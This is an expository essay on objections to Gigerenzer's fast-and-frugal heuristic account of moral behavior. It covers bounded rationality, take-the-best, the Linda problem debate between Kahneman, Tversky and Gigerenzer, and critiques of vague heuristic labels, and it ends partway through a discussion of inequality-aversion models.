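# Objections to explaining moral behavior by fast-and-frugal heuristics

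## What fast-and-frugal accounts say about moral behavior

A fast-and-frugal heuristic is a simple rule for deciding with little information and little calculation. Much of the early research on such rules used tasks with a checkable answer, such as judging which of two cities is larger. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer has since extended the idea to morals. In *Moral Satisficing* (2010), he argued that much of what people do in morally significant situations comes from everyday social rules, such as copying one's friends or keeping a preset option, and that the same rule can lead to good or bad conduct depending on the surroundings. His proposal competes with explanations based only on a person's character, moral reasoning, or inborn sense of right and wrong.

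### Bounded rationality and Simon's scissors

The theory begins with Herbert Simon, the American economist and cognitive scientist who introduced the term "bounded rationality" in the 1950s. Economists of the time modelled a decision-maker who knows every option, foresees every consequence and picks the best. In the standard version, this person multiplies the value x of each possible consequence of an option by its probability p, adds the products (EV = Σ pᵢxᵢ), and chooses the option with the highest total. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality*, Simon wanted a replacement that fits the information and computing power that real organisms have in the environments where they live. One of his examples was chess, which some people play very well even though the textbook method for finding the optimal move would require evaluating more positions than there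 are molecules in the universe.

Simon proposed that people set an aspiration level, look at options one after another and take the first that meets it. He called this satisficing, and at first he thought it was a poor substitute, something people do because they "have not the wits to maximize".

He later compared rational behavior to a pair of scissors, with one blade representing the structure of the task and the other what the person's mind can compute. Nobody can work out how scissors cut by examining only one blade. Similarly, a psychologist who interviews people about their values, or scans their brains while they think about a dilemma, has examined only the mind and lacks half of the explanation of moral behavior.

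Gigerenzer adopts Simon's scissors analogy and defines the main terms. A heuristic is a mental process that uses only part of the available information and does not compute a maximum or minimum. He uses "satisficing" for reliance on any such process, not only for Simon's aspiration-level rule. The adaptive toolbox is the collection of heuristics that a person has and chooses among. Ecological rationality is the degree to which a heuristic succeeds in a given environment, by a stated measure, compared with rival strategies. Calling a heuristic good or bad therefore requires naming the environment, the measure and the rival.

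Gigerenzer also claims, as Simon's early writings do not, that a shortcut can be more accurate than a more complex method. Textbooks usually say that shortcuts give up some accuracy to save effort. His standard example comes from investing. Harry Markowitz won a Nobel Prize for a method that computes the best mix of assets from estimates of their returns and risks, but for his own retirement savings he used the 1/N rule, splitting the money equally over N funds and ignoring their past performance. When DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal compared the two approaches in 2009, the equal split did better even though the optimizing method had ten years of stock data. With 50 assets, the optimizing method would need about 500 years of data to outperform the equal split. Its estimates contain sampling error, which with short records does more harm than the crudeness of the equal split.

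Gigerenzer presents his comparison between portfolios and moral choices as an analogy. Moral choices seldom have an agreed measure of return. He uses the comparison to introduce a distinction from the statistician L. J. Savage between "small worlds", where a person knows all the options, consequences and probabilities, and "large worlds", where surprises can happen. Calculating the best action makes sense in a small world, but he thinks most moral life takes place in large ones.

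### Take-the-best, step by step

Take-the-best, the program's best-known heuristic, shows what its advocates mean by a fully specified rule, though it has nothing to do with morals. Gigerenzer and Daniel Goldstein published it in 1996. It uses cues to judge which of two objects scores higher on some criterion. A cue is a single feature of a situation that a decision rule can respond to. Hertwig and Herzog (2009), in *Fast and Frugal Heuristics*, define the validity of a cue as v = R/P, where P is the number of pairs in which the two objects differ on the cue and R is the number of those pairs in which the cue points to the right answer. If 20 pairs of cities differ in whether they have a first-division football team, and the city with the team is larger in 16 of them, the validity of the football cue is 16/20, or 0.8.

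Take two invented cities and four yes-or-no cues, with the most valid at the top:

| Cue | City A | City B |
|---|---|---|
| National capital | no | no |
| First-division football team | yes | no |
| University | no | yes |
| International airport | no | yes |

The search rule is to look up cues in order of validity. The stopping rule is to end the search at the first cue on which one city has a "yes" and the other does not. The decision rule is to choose the city with the "yes", or to guess if the cues run out. Neither city is the capital, so the person moves on to football, where only City A has a "yes". She stops there and infers that City A is larger. She never looks up the university or the airport, although both favor City B. Someone who counted the "yes" entries, which is called tallying, would have chosen City B by two to one.

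Whether take-the-best or counting does better over many pairs depends on the environment. Suppose the proper weights of the cues halve at each step, for example 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/16. Each cue then outweighs all the later ones together (1/4 is more than 1/8 + 1/16 = 3/16), so later cues can't overturn the first difference. Hertwig and Herzog point out that no weighted sum of the cues can beat take-the-best in such an environment. Where the cues are about equally good, counting does better. They also report a test on 20 real datasets from biology, economics, sociology and other fields, in which the researchers fitted each method to one half of the data and used it to predict the other half. Take-the-best got 71% of the comparisons right using fewer than three cues on average, slightly better than the 68% for multiple regression, a standard statistical method that weighs all the cues.

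Suppose a second person looks up all four cues, adds up the halving weights of each city's "yes" answers and picks the city with the higher total. City A gets 1/4 and City B gets 3/16, so she also picks City A. With these weights, she will agree with the user of take-the-best on every pair in which any cue differs. A researcher therefore can't tell the two apart from their answers alone, but can easily do so by recording what they look up, in what order and when they stop.

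An as-if model predicts choices without claiming to describe the steps that produce them. The economist Milton Friedman defended such models in 1953. They let an economist say that people behave as if they maximized utility while granting that they don't actually do so. A process model states how a person searches for information, when the search stops and how the choice follows. In *A framework for building cognitive process models*, Jarecki, Tan and Jenny (2020) write that researchers use the term "process model" widely but rarely agree on its meaning. They define such a model as one that specifies how the mind transforms information and makes predictions about the process as well as the behavior. Hertwig and Herzog want fast-and-frugal heuristics to meet this standard, with search, stopping and decision rules that describe how people actually decide. Fast-and-frugal accounts of moral behavior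 have the same aim, but the standard is much harder to meet in that domain.

### Two hypotheses about moral behavior

Gigerenzer writes his first hypothesis as a non-numerical formula, moral behavior = f(mind, environment). It means that the same mental rule can produce opposite conduct in different settings, so observers who infer a trait from conduct will often be wrong. His main illustration is organ donation. About 12% of Germans but 99.9% of Austrians counted as potential donors, and he attributes this gap to the legal default rather than to a difference in kindness. He also expects people's conduct to differ from their professed values, particularly when the default conflicts with those values.

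The second hypothesis is that the same social heuristics guide moral and nonmoral behavior. Societies keep redrawing the line between morals and personal taste, which Gigerenzer calls the moral rim. Europeans long regarded smoking near others and wasting energy as private matters, but many now consider them wrong. He conjectures that the underlying rule stays the same when the line moves. In the German town of Schönau, where "green" electricity was the default, almost everyone kept it, although nearly half of the citizens had strongly opposed its introduction. In towns where conventional power was the default, about 1% chose green. Drivers also tended to keep the default when buying car insurance, which hardly anyone considers a moral matter. In Pennsylvania, the default was the more expensive policy, with an unrestricted right to sue, and 79% of drivers bought it. In New Jersey, the default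 was the cheaper policy, and 30% bought the expensive one.

These comparisons show that defaults matter in both moral and non-moral decisions, but not that the same mental rule is at work in both. Gigerenzer says that nobody knows whether the same people follow defaults in both cases. The hypothesis does explain why he avoids the phrase "moral heuristics", which the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2008), in *Fast, Frugal, and (Sometimes) Wrong*, uses for shortcuts that lead to moral errors.

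### Four sample rules

To find candidates for the toolbox, Gigerenzer asks what morality was originally for. He follows Darwin, who thought that groups whose members stick together and help each other would prevail over groups whose members do not. If so, the rules behind moral behavior should be rules that coordinate groups, and they need not look like commandments. "Don't kill" is a poor candidate in his view, because societies differ so much over which killings they permit or even require. He offers four rules as a start:

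- Imitate your peers: do what the majority of your peers do.
- Divide equally (1/N): to distribute a resource, give each party the same share.
- Tit-for-tat: be kind in the first encounter, remember only your partner's last move, and then copy it.
- Keep the default: if there is a default, do nothing about it.

Imitation can lead a person to give to charity or to discriminate against a minority, depending on what the majority does. Gigerenzer uses it to explain a finding about American teenagers who publicly vowed to abstain from sex before marriage. They were as likely to have premarital sex as comparable teenagers who had made no vow, and less likely to use contraception when they did. If teenagers do what their friends do, a vow by itself should change little. The finding is consistent with imitation, but equally consistent with any other account on which such vows have little effect.

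Equal division is the clearest case of a rule whose result depends on the setting, because the effect is simple arithmetic. Gigerenzer takes the example from work by Hertwig, Davis and Sulloway on parents who try to treat their children alike. Suppose parents have one unit of attention to give each year and always split it equally among the children at home. Their children are born three years apart, and each leaves at 18. With two children, each receives 10.5 units in total. With three, the eldest and the youngest receive 8.5 units each and the middle child receives 7, because only the middle child never has the parents to itself. The same fair rule therefore produces an unintended inequality in the larger family.

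Tit-for-tat also shows that the same rule can produce different behavior. Two spouses who both follow it will start kindly and stay kind. If one follows it and the other is always nasty, the first will be kind once and nasty from then on. An observer who met only the second couple might attribute the first spouse's nastiness to character, although that spouse follows the same rule as the happy couple. After a single hostile act, two people who both play tit-for-tat can go on retaliating without end. This can be fixed by changing one building block of the rule, so that a person retaliates only after two hostile acts in a row. Gigerenzer thinks that people can build new heuristics from old parts in the same way.

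The environment also limits which rules a person can use. Nobody can keep a default when no option is set as the default, or imitate peers who are not there. Where several rules remain available, he suggests, drawing on the anthropologist Alan Fiske, that the type of social relationship helps determine which one people use. People who keep track of favors, as in a babysitting circle, tend to divide equally. People in a hierarchy tend to follow another rule, to do what an authority asks.

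Researchers who test people one at a time will see little imitation, so Gigerenzer asks for studies of groups as well as individuals. He also asks researchers to study natural settings as well as invented dilemmas, and what people do as well as what they report.

### How much the theory claims

Gigerenzer says that heuristics underlie "much (not all)" of moral behavior, so a person who thinks hard about a moral problem and acts on the conclusion is not a counterexample. He allows that the minority who override a default may be weighing consequences or applying the golden rule. He also thinks character matters, but only shows in interaction with particular environments. The four rules are selected examples, and he says that researchers are far from having a complete list. He describes his remarks on social relationships as single examples rather than a systematic theory of social environments.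 He calls the whole essay an invitation to discuss morality in terms of bounded rationality, and by no means a finished theory.

Gigerenzer also limits the claim to how people actually behave. In an earlier chapter, *Moral intuition = fast and frugal heuristics?* (2008), he wrote that heuristics "provide explanations of actual behavior; they are not normative ideals", while granting that their existence raises normative questions. In keeping with this, his 2010 essay does not say whether anyone ought to donate organs, but he does say that those who want more donors would do better to change the default than to send out leaflets. The descriptive theory thus comes with practical advice about how to reach a goal once someone has chosen it.

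*Moral Intuition* (Gigerenzer, 2023), the latest full statement, keeps most of this but shifts the emphasis. It again holds that the same heuristic can solve moral and nonmoral problems, takes group coherence from Darwin, and locates virtue in environments as well as in people. Because the chapter appeared in a book on intuition, *The Intelligence of Intuition*, it focuses on a dispute over where moral judgments come from. Lawrence Kohlberg held that the moral sense is reflective and rational; Jonathan Haidt holds that it is intuitive. Gigerenzer now rejects the choice between these views and argues that both intuition and deliberation play a part in moral behavior. In his account, people may deliberate their way to a rule that becomes automatic over a lifetime or over generations, or they may judge by intuition and supply the reasons afterwards. The book's preface describes intuition in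 general as the unconscious use of adaptive heuristics. The book also adds comradeship to imitation and fairness among the topics of what Gigerenzer calls ecological morality.

The 2023 version gives deliberation a more explicit role than the 2010 essay did. This change should make the theory easier to accept for those who think people sometimes act on reasons. It also lets the theory accommodate a wider range of conduct.

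Some of the disputes about the theory are older than its application to morals and go back to an exchange between Gigerenzer and Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky in 1996. The main objections to the moral version are these:

- The names of the heuristics are vague, and their advocates fit them to behavior after the fact.
- There is little evidence that people go through the steps that the rules describe when they share, help or punish.
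- The theory does not settle which heuristic a person will use on a given occasion.
- Claims that a heuristic suits its environment risk circularity.
- Heuristics that work well elsewhere may produce systematic errors in morals.
- Moral judgments respond to how acts, intentions and harms are related, which simple cues do not capture.
- People differ from one another in stable ways that the emphasis on environments understates.
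- An explanation by heuristics leaves too little room for reasons and agency.

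## What Kahneman and Gigerenzer disagreed about

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky began the heuristics-and-biases program in the early 1970s. They looked for systematic errors in people's judgments and inferred from them the mental shortcuts behind the errors. A person who relies on representativeness judges how probable something is by how closely it resembles a type. A person who relies on availability judges how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. (Kahneman later treated both as attribute substitution, in which people answer an easier question in place of a hard one.)

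Gigerenzer argued in *How to Make Cognitive Illusions Disappear* (1991) that most of the supposed errors were not errors and that the shortcuts were too vague to explain anything. Kahneman and Tversky answered in *On the Reality of Cognitive Illusions* (1996) that he had misdescribed their work. Gigerenzer replied in the same issue of *Psychological Review*, and each side added a postscript.

Kahneman and Gigerenzer disagreed about the normative question of whether someone who departs from probability theory in judging a single case has made a mistake. They also disagreed about the explanatory question of whether "representativeness" and "availability" are theories or just words that fit any result. One can side with Kahneman and Tversky on the normative question and with Gigerenzer on the explanatory one, as the philosopher Vranas largely did in *Gigerenzer's normative critique of Kahneman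 and Tversky* (2000).

### The Linda problem

In 1983 Tversky and Kahneman described a woman named Linda, who is 31, single, outspoken and very bright. She studied philosophy, cared deeply about discrimination and social justice, and joined antinuclear demonstrations. They asked people which was more probable: that Linda is a bank teller, or that she is a bank teller and is active in the feminist movement.

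Of 142 people, 85% judged Linda more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. But every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, so "feminist bank teller" can't be more probable. This follows from the conjunction rule, P(A and B) ≤ P(A). Tversky and Kahneman called the popular answer the conjunction fallacy. They explained it by representativeness, arguing that people chose it because Linda resembles a feminist bank teller more than she resembles a bank teller.

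Gigerenzer compared the results for different wordings. When the plain option read "a bank teller whether or not she is active in the feminist movement", 57% still broke the rule. When people chose which option they would bet on for an imaginary $10 prize, 56% did. Far fewer people broke the rule when researchers asked about numbers of people, such as how many of 100 people who fit Linda's description are bank tellers and how many are bank tellers and active in the feminist movement. In experiments that Klaus Fiedler published in 1988, 22% broke the rule when the total was 100 and 17% when the total varied. He had found 91% and 83% with the single-case wording.

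Tversky and Kahneman had found the same effect in 1983. They asked people how many of the 100 men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and how many were both over 55 and had had one. The share of people who broke the rule was 65% when they answered in percentages and 25% when they answered in numbers of men. Reversing the order of the questions lowered the 25% to 11%. Both sides therefore agreed that asking for counts helps when people see both questions together. They disagreed about why it helps, and about whether people who gave the usual answer about Linda had made a mistake.

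### Whether a judgment about one case can be an error

Gigerenzer first appealed to frequentist statistics, which defines probability as the relative frequency of an event in a long series. The mathematician Richard von Mises, a leading frequentist, held that the "probability of death" of one particular person has no meaning. Linda is also one particular person, so for a frequentist the conjunction rule does not apply to her, and people do not violate it when they judge her more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller.

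Gigerenzer made the same case about overconfidence. In one of his experiments, people answering general-knowledge questions were 67% confident on average but got 52% right. When the same people estimated how many of each 50 questions they had answered correctly, their estimates were within about a percentage point of the truth. He concluded that confidence in a single answer and a long-run success rate are different things, and that a gap between them does not violate the laws of probability.

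Gigerenzer's other argument, made in *On Narrow Norms and Vague Heuristics* (1996), his reply to Kahneman and Tversky, was that they applied the conjunction rule without asking what people took the words to mean. In ordinary English, "probable" can mean plausible. He also cited studies in which some 20 to 50% of participants seemed to infer that "Linda is a bank teller" meant she was not a feminist. For them, the choice was between a bank teller who is a feminist and one who isn't. Neither group contains the other, so they made no mistake in thinking the feminist more likely.

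Kahneman and Tversky called Gigerenzer's position "normative agnosticism" and thought it far too permissive. They argued that someone who gives a probability of 0.99 both to an event and to its not happening has surely made a mistake. The conjunction rule requires only a comparison, not numbers, and it rests on logic, because A is true whenever "A and B" is true. They pointed out that any given person is less likely to die within a week than within a year, and that most people would treat a denial of this as false rather than meaningless. They also noted that most people preferred a bet on "feminist bank teller" to a bet on "bank teller", even though the second bet wins whenever the first does, and sometimes when the first loses. The betting version avoids the ambiguity of "probable", though a person could still read "bank teller" as excluding feminists.

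Kahneman and Tversky wrote that the frequentist objection applied to only two of the 12 biases in their best-known article, from 1974. Gigerenzer counted 13 biases and thought the objection applied to five. He also found it odd that they defended a norm by appealing to the public's intuitions when they had used the same norm to show that those intuitions were wrong.

Vranas found that the two sides had partly misunderstood each other. Kahneman and Tversky thought Gigerenzer was saying that no norms apply to single-case judgments. Gigerenzer told Vranas that he did not hold this view. He objected that Kahneman and Tversky had assumed their norms without defending them, and he thought the popularity of frequentism put the burden of proof on them.

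Vranas thought it fair to ask for a defense and tried to supply one. People can be more or less confident that Linda is a bank teller, whether or not a frequentist calls that confidence a probability. One reason to keep this confidence in line with the probability rules is that anyone who breaks the rules is open to a set of bets that loses money whatever happens (the Dutch book argument).

Suppose a woman is 30% confident that Linda is a feminist bank teller but only 20% confident that she is a bank teller, and will trade bets at those prices. She pays 30 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if Linda is a feminist bank teller, and sells for 20 cents a ticket that pays $1 if Linda is a bank teller, which leaves her 10 cents down. She can't win the 10 cents back, because whenever the ticket she bought pays out, she must also pay out on the one she sold. Vranas also cites a 1998 proof by the philosopher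 James Joyce that doesn't rely on bets. Given some reasonable assumptions about how to measure accuracy, it shows that for any set of beliefs that breaks the rules of probability, there is another set that obeys them and is more accurate however the facts turn out.

Gigerenzer answered Vranas that a norm must be justified for the particular problem. Vranas replied that these arguments hold whatever the problem is about, so Gigerenzer would have to show what is wrong with them. Vranas agreed that other statistical rules need more care. Nobody should apply a base rate (how common something is in a population) without checking, for example, that the case was drawn at random from that population.

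Gigerenzer (2024), in *The rationality wars*, a retrospective on the debate, still holds that people are free to apply probabilities to single events but not to impose the practice on others. He now adds that inconsistency seems to do people little harm. He, Hal Arkes and Ralph Hertwig looked at more than 100 studies of people with circular preferences, who prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. In theory a trader could take all these people's money, but they found no evidence that this happens. They also searched more than a thousand articles for evidence that other inconsistencies, including violations of the conjunction rule, cause harm, and found none.

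These findings weaken the practical case for worrying about the Linda problem. They are less effective against Vranas's argument, because he had already granted that a Dutch book shows only that someone could exploit a person, not that anyone will. He takes that possibility as a sign that something is wrong with the person's beliefs. Kahneman and Tversky have the better argument here, because someone who reads both statements about Linda literally and is still more confident in the longer one has made a mistake. Gigerenzer's point about language is relevant to how many of the 85% made that mistake.

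### Biased judgments of frequency

Kahneman and Tversky gave several counterexamples to the claim that people go wrong only when judging single cases, and not when estimating frequencies. In one, people estimated how many seven-letter words in four pages of text end in "-ing" and, elsewhere in the same questionnaire, how many have "n" as their sixth letter. Every seven-letter word ending in "-ing" has "n" as its sixth letter, but the median estimate for "-ing" words was nearly three times as high. We would expect this from availability, because "-ing" words come to mind more easily.

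Kahneman and Tversky also retested the Linda problem by asking Stanford students to estimate how many of 1,000 women like Linda fit a category. Of the 36 students who estimated the numbers of both "bank tellers" and "bank tellers and active feminists", 64% obeyed the conjunction rule. Other students saw only one of these categories. The 33 who estimated the number of bank tellers gave a median answer in the range 13–20, while the 31 who estimated the number of bank tellers and active feminists gave a median of more than 50. Kahneman and Tversky concluded that asking for counts helps people notice that one group contains the other, but only if they can compare the two, and that otherwise people still judge by resemblance.

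Gigerenzer replied that none of these students had contradicted themselves, since none had answered both questions. Kahneman and Tversky had already compared this argument to rejecting a drug trial because no patient took both drugs. In their postscript they added that the difference in answers needed an explanation whether or not anyone called it an error, and that Gigerenzer had offered none. Gigerenzer also said he had never claimed that all frequency judgments are accurate, and that he had published models of when they are and when they aren't. This is true, though his 1991 title and his talk of illusions that "disappear" could suggest the stronger claim.

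Hertwig, a colleague of Gigerenzer's, offered an alternative explanation. "Bank tellers and active feminists" might mean the two groups added together, as in "we invited friends and colleagues". He tested this in Munich with groups of 30 students. Out of 1,000 women like Linda, they estimated on average that 132 were bank tellers and 337 were "bank tellers and active feminists". The effect disappeared with the clearer phrase "bank tellers who are active in the feminist movement", for which the average estimate was 125.

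Kahneman didn't believe that students had misread "and", so he and Hertwig designed further experiments together, with Barbara Mellers as arbiter. Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman (2001), in *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?*, report three of them. Each participant judged how many of 100 people like Linda fell into just one of the disputed categories. The crucial phrase was "bank tellers and are feminists". Hertwig thought it too clear to produce the effect, and Kahneman predicted that the effect would remain. The experiments differed in how many other categories, such as high school teachers, the participants judged alongside. The average estimates were:

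| Category judged | One other category | No other category | Five others, ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank tellers | 24.6 | 21.4 | 14.3 |
| Bank tellers "and" feminists | 39.9 | 30.4 | 26.4 |
| Bank tellers "and are" feminists | 40.2 | 21.8 | 22.8 |
| Bank tellers "who are" feminists | 34.6 | 23.1 | not tested |

Kahneman's prediction held when participants judged other categories too, and Hertwig's held when they didn't, which neither had expected. Kahneman suggested, admittedly after the fact, that people read carefully when they see a category alone but think of a typical member when they compare it with others. Hertwig noted that adding five categories had lowered the estimate for bank tellers but had hardly changed the estimate for "and are", though this comparison is loose because the students came from different universities. He accepted that ambiguity was only one factor, and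 Kahneman accepted that they had found conditions in which people override representativeness.

In a preregistered replication, *Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias* (2021), Chandrashekar, Cheng and colleagues report that 1,032 participants again showed the effect for Linda. They found no support for Hertwig's ambiguity explanation. A second character from the original study, a bohemian dropout named James, produced no effect. FORRT, which keeps an online atlas of replications, lists the outcome as mixed. For Linda, the evidence favors Kahneman and Tversky's claim that frequency judgments can go wrong too, but the effect depends on the character and the set-up in ways neither side predicted.

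### Whether "representativeness" explains anything

Gigerenzer's objection to the shortcuts as explanations does not depend on whether people make errors. He argued that the explanations often just restate the finding. In one experiment, Kahneman and Tversky gave people short descriptions of men, supposedly drawn at random from 30 engineers and 70 lawyers, and asked how likely each man was to be an engineer. Other people heard that there were 70 engineers and 30 lawyers, but gave much the same answers. By Bayes' theorem, the two kinds of information should combine like this:

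P(engineer | description) / P(lawyer | description) = [P(description | engineer) / P(description | lawyer)] × [P(engineer) / P(lawyer)]

The last factor is the base rate, which is 30/70 for one group and 70/30 for the other. The factor before it measures how much better the description fits an engineer than a lawyer. People used the fit and neglected the base rate. Kahneman and Tversky explained this by saying that people judge by representativeness, which here means fit. Gigerenzer thought this only restated the finding it was meant to explain.

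Gigerenzer also complained that the list of shortcuts was too flexible. A researcher can attribute it to representativeness when people give base rates too little weight, and to anchoring, another of Kahneman and Tversky's shortcuts, when they give them too much. He thought their account of the frequency effect was no better. They wrote that counts make the correct answer obvious by providing a "salient cue". Gigerenzer thought this only restated the effect, and compared it to the doctor in Molière who explains that opium makes people sleepy because of its dormitive properties.

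Kahneman and Tversky replied that researchers don't have to define representativeness in advance because they can measure it. In their experiments, one group read a personality sketch and ranked occupations or fields of study by how well the person matched the stereotype of each. Another group ranked them by how probable they were for that person. A third group, without the sketch, ranked them by how common they were. The rankings by resemblance and by probability were nearly identical, and the probability rankings did not shift toward the base rates. Psychologists study loudness and fairness in the same way, relying on participants' understanding of the words.

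This is a good answer to the charge that representativeness fits any result, because a difference between the two rankings would have counted against the hypothesis. But the measurement doesn't show how people judge resemblance, or when they will rely on it rather than on something else. Kahneman's surprise at the joint experiment shows how much this matters. He had a measurable concept and a clear prediction, but he could not have predicted from the theory that removing one unrelated question would make the effect vanish.

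In their postscript, Kahneman and Tversky said that much good psychology would fail Gigerenzer's test. For example, the Gestalt principles, such as people's tendency to see similar items as a group, don't settle how people will group the items in every picture, but they remain valuable and have outlasted early attempts to turn them into models. Gigerenzer answered in his own postscript that a theory can fail by being wrong or by being indeterminate. He thought being indeterminate might be worse, because nobody can prove, disprove or improve such a theory.

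Gigerenzer has not changed his mind. In 2024 he wrote that the process behind the three original shortcuts "remains nebulous". He also recalled that, after a talk he gave at Stanford in 1990, Tversky said publicly that he himself had no theory or hypotheses, only empirical generalizations, and so could not be refuted. This is an opponent's memory of a heated discussion 34 years earlier, and it fits poorly with the hypotheses Tversky tested in print. But Vranas, who rejected much of Gigerenzer's case on norms, thought Gigerenzer was on the right track about explanation.

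### The standard of explanation

Gigerenzer makes three demands of his opponents. A good explanation should specify the process step by step. It should yield predictions before the results are in, including some that could turn out false. It should also state when people will or won't use the process, and when it will lead them astray.

Gigerenzer's own example in 1991 was the theory of probabilistic mental models, which he developed with Ulrich Hoffrage and Heinz Kleinbölting. It covers questions such as which of two cities is larger. A person searches through cues much as in take-the-best, and her confidence in the answer equals the validity of the cue that decided it.

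The theory also predicts when people will be overconfident. If experimenters pick tricky questions, cues that usually work will mislead people more often than usual, and confidence will exceed accuracy. If experimenters draw the questions at random from a natural set, such as all large German cities, overconfidence should vanish. Kahneman and Tversky cited studies with random questions in which it vanished, and others, with slightly harder questions, in which it remained substantial. The prediction was therefore at least partly wrong. By Gigerenzer's standard the theory is still respectable, because researchers could find out where it was wrong.

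Kahneman and Tversky's point about Gestalt psychology is a reason not to reject an explanation as false just because it is imprecise. People may well judge by resemblance even if nobody can specify how, and they may well imitate their peers even if nobody can specify when. But Gigerenzer did not accept this defense from Kahneman and Tversky, so he can't rely on it for his own account of moral behavior.

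## Vague labels and explanations fitted after the fact

Gigerenzer's complaint about "representativeness" is easy to turn against "imitate your peers". Suppose most of a student's friends cheat on an exam, she cheats too, and a psychologist explains this by saying that she used the imitate-your-peers heuristic. A critic can object as follows:

1. A label that only restates a behavior does not explain it.
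2. To say that someone who did what most of her peers did "used imitate-your-peers" only restates what she did.
3. So the label does not explain what she did.

The conclusion follows, but both premises need qualifying. Even Molière's doctor conveys a little when he says opium has a power to cause sleep. He rules out boredom as the reason the patient dozed off, and he implies that the drug will work on the next patient. A label can therefore attribute an event to one cause rather than another without saying how the cause works. That explains only a little, and Gigerenzer wants more from a theory.

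Premise 2 is false if we take the heuristic literally. Suppose most of a student's peers cheat. If she imitates them, she finds out what they are doing and cheats too, but she would have stayed honest if most of them had. Another student might decide to cheat before hearing anything about her peers. Both students do what the majority does, but only the first imitated anyone, so the claim that a student imitated her peers goes beyond describing her behavior. The premise is much closer to the truth when the psychologist's only evidence of imitation is that the student did what the majority did.

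### Undefined terms, redescription and extra rules

Critics who call the theory vague may have any of three faults in mind, and each needs a different remedy.

One objection is that the terms are undefined. Suppose three of a teenager's five closest friends drink, but only 12 of her 30 classmates do. Imitating her peers should lead her to drink if her peers are her friends, but not if they are her classmates. Gigerenzer doesn't define peers, so a researcher can pick whichever group fits after seeing what she does. He writes that a teenager who imitates will make a virginity pledge if her friends make one, and will have sex at 16 if her friends already do. Imitation can therefore explain both making the pledge and breaking it. Her friends may do both, so the two explanations are consistent, but he gives no figures on what the pledgers' friends actually did. Researchers could fix the problem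 by choosing the peer group and recording its behavior before they see what the teenager does.

Another fault is redescription. In Austria, anyone who does nothing counts as a potential organ donor, so the 99.9% figure is the share of people who did nothing. Saying that they followed a rule of doing nothing adds little. Some may not have known there was a decision to make, and they would have kept the default without using a heuristic. The count of potential donors also partly measures the law itself. Gigerenzer cites an estimate by Abadie and Gay that, after accounting for other factors, actual donation rates are 25–30% higher in countries with presumed consent, a far smaller difference than that between 12% and 99.9%.

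The remaining fault is adding a new rule for each new finding. Suppose an employee's colleagues pad their expenses. If she joins in, the explanation is that she imitated her peers. If she copies one admired colleague who refuses, Gigerenzer has a variant called "imitate the successful". If she does what her manager asks, he has "if a person is an authority, follow requests". He uses that rule to account for Stanley Milgram's experiments, in which most participants obeyed instructions to give a stranger electric shocks. Each rule may be clear, but together they fit almost anything she does unless someone states beforehand which one she will use.

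Gigerenzer recognizes this fault in other people's theories. Hertwig and Gigerenzer (2011), in *Behavioral inconsistencies do not imply inconsistent strategies*, criticize economists for rescuing expected utility theory by adding adjustable parameters whenever people choose inconsistently. They point out that cumulative prospect theory, a well-known successor, has five. A toolbox that gains a heuristic with each new finding has the same defect.

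### Gigerenzer's tests applied to his own rules

Gigerenzer attacks empty explanations most fully in his 1998 paper "Surrogates for Theories". He uses "surrogate" to mean something vague or practically unfalsifiable that stands in for a theory. *Theories in Psychology* (2013), a blog post that quotes the paper at length, includes his story of spending a day and a night in a library with psychology journals from the 1920s and 1930s. He found careful but forgotten experiments, and he blamed their neglect on a lack of theory.

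A later, shorter version, the Association for Psychological Science's *Surrogates for Theory*, lists three kinds:

- A one-word explanation is a broad noun with no mechanism behind it. Psychologists have used "representativeness" to explain why people expect a run of reds at roulette to end, and also why they expect a basketball player's run of hits to continue.
- A circular restatement is the finding itself in slightly different words.
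- A list of dichotomies sorts behavior under headings such as "System 1" (fast, intuitive thinking) and "System 2" (slow, reflective thinking) without modelling either.

He made the same complaint in *Personal Reflections on Theory and Psychology* (2010), the year he published his four moral rules. In *Can psychology learn from the natural sciences* (2024), he added as-if theories to the surrogates. So it is fair to ask whether each of his own rules has a stated mechanism, does more than restate the behavior it explains, and yields predictions that could fail.

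Tit-for-tat passes this test most easily because it specifies every move. If a partner is kind, then nasty, then kind, someone playing tit-for-tat will be kind in the first two rounds, nasty in the third and kind in the fourth. Someone who holds grudges would still be nasty in the fourth, so the two explanations predict different moves. The experimenter decides which moves count as kind in a laboratory game, but a researcher studying a marriage would have to decide that before looking at the couple's behavior.

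Gigerenzer dismisses "inequality aversion" as a circular restatement of the fact that people split money equally. His own explanation, that people have a rule to split things equally, sounds just as circular, but it has consequences that don't follow from restating the finding, such as middle children receiving less parental attention. The rule avoids the objection as long as the researcher says in advance what people are dividing and among whom.

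The imitation heuristic is only partly specified. It determines what a person does once she knows how her peers behave, but not how many peers she checks or when she stops looking. Once the peer group is fixed, the heuristic makes a prediction that could easily be wrong.

The default rule comes closest to failing, though it does imply that changing the default will change what people do. Johnson and Goldstein tested this online by asking Americans to imagine that they had just moved to a new state and had to confirm or change their organ donor status. More than 80% ended up as donors when donating was the default, and about half as many when it was not, though changing took no effort in either case. When there was no default, a large majority signed up. These results are evidence for the default effect, but "people keep defaults because they have a rule of keeping defaults" doesn't explain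 it. Gigerenzer suggests that the rule's function is to help hold a society together through shared defaults. This might explain why people came to have such a rule, but not what goes on in someone's mind when she leaves a box ticked.

Even so, the default rule is more definite than an appeal to intuition. Someone who attributes a moral judgment only to intuition, or to System 1, hasn't said which feature of the situation produced it or which way it will go. Each of Gigerenzer's rules specifies a feature (a default, a majority, a number of recipients, or a partner's last move) and the response to it.

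### Three explanations of an equal split

Suppose Anna receives $12 to divide between herself and Ben, a stranger who must accept whatever she gives him. She gives him $6. She may have used the equality heuristic, she may dislike unequal outcomes, or she may fear disapproval if she keeps more.

Gigerenzer's charge of circularity is unfair to the best-known version of the second explanation. The economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt published a formal model in 1999. In its simplest form, a person who has more than the other values an outcome at

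U = own money − β × (own money − other's money)

where β measures how much she minds being ahead. Each dollar Anna gives away costs her $1 and narrows the gap by $2. Giving is therefore worth it to her if 2β is greater than 1, or β > 1/2. If so, she will go on giving until they are equal, because after that she would fall behind. If β is below 1/2, she will keep everything.

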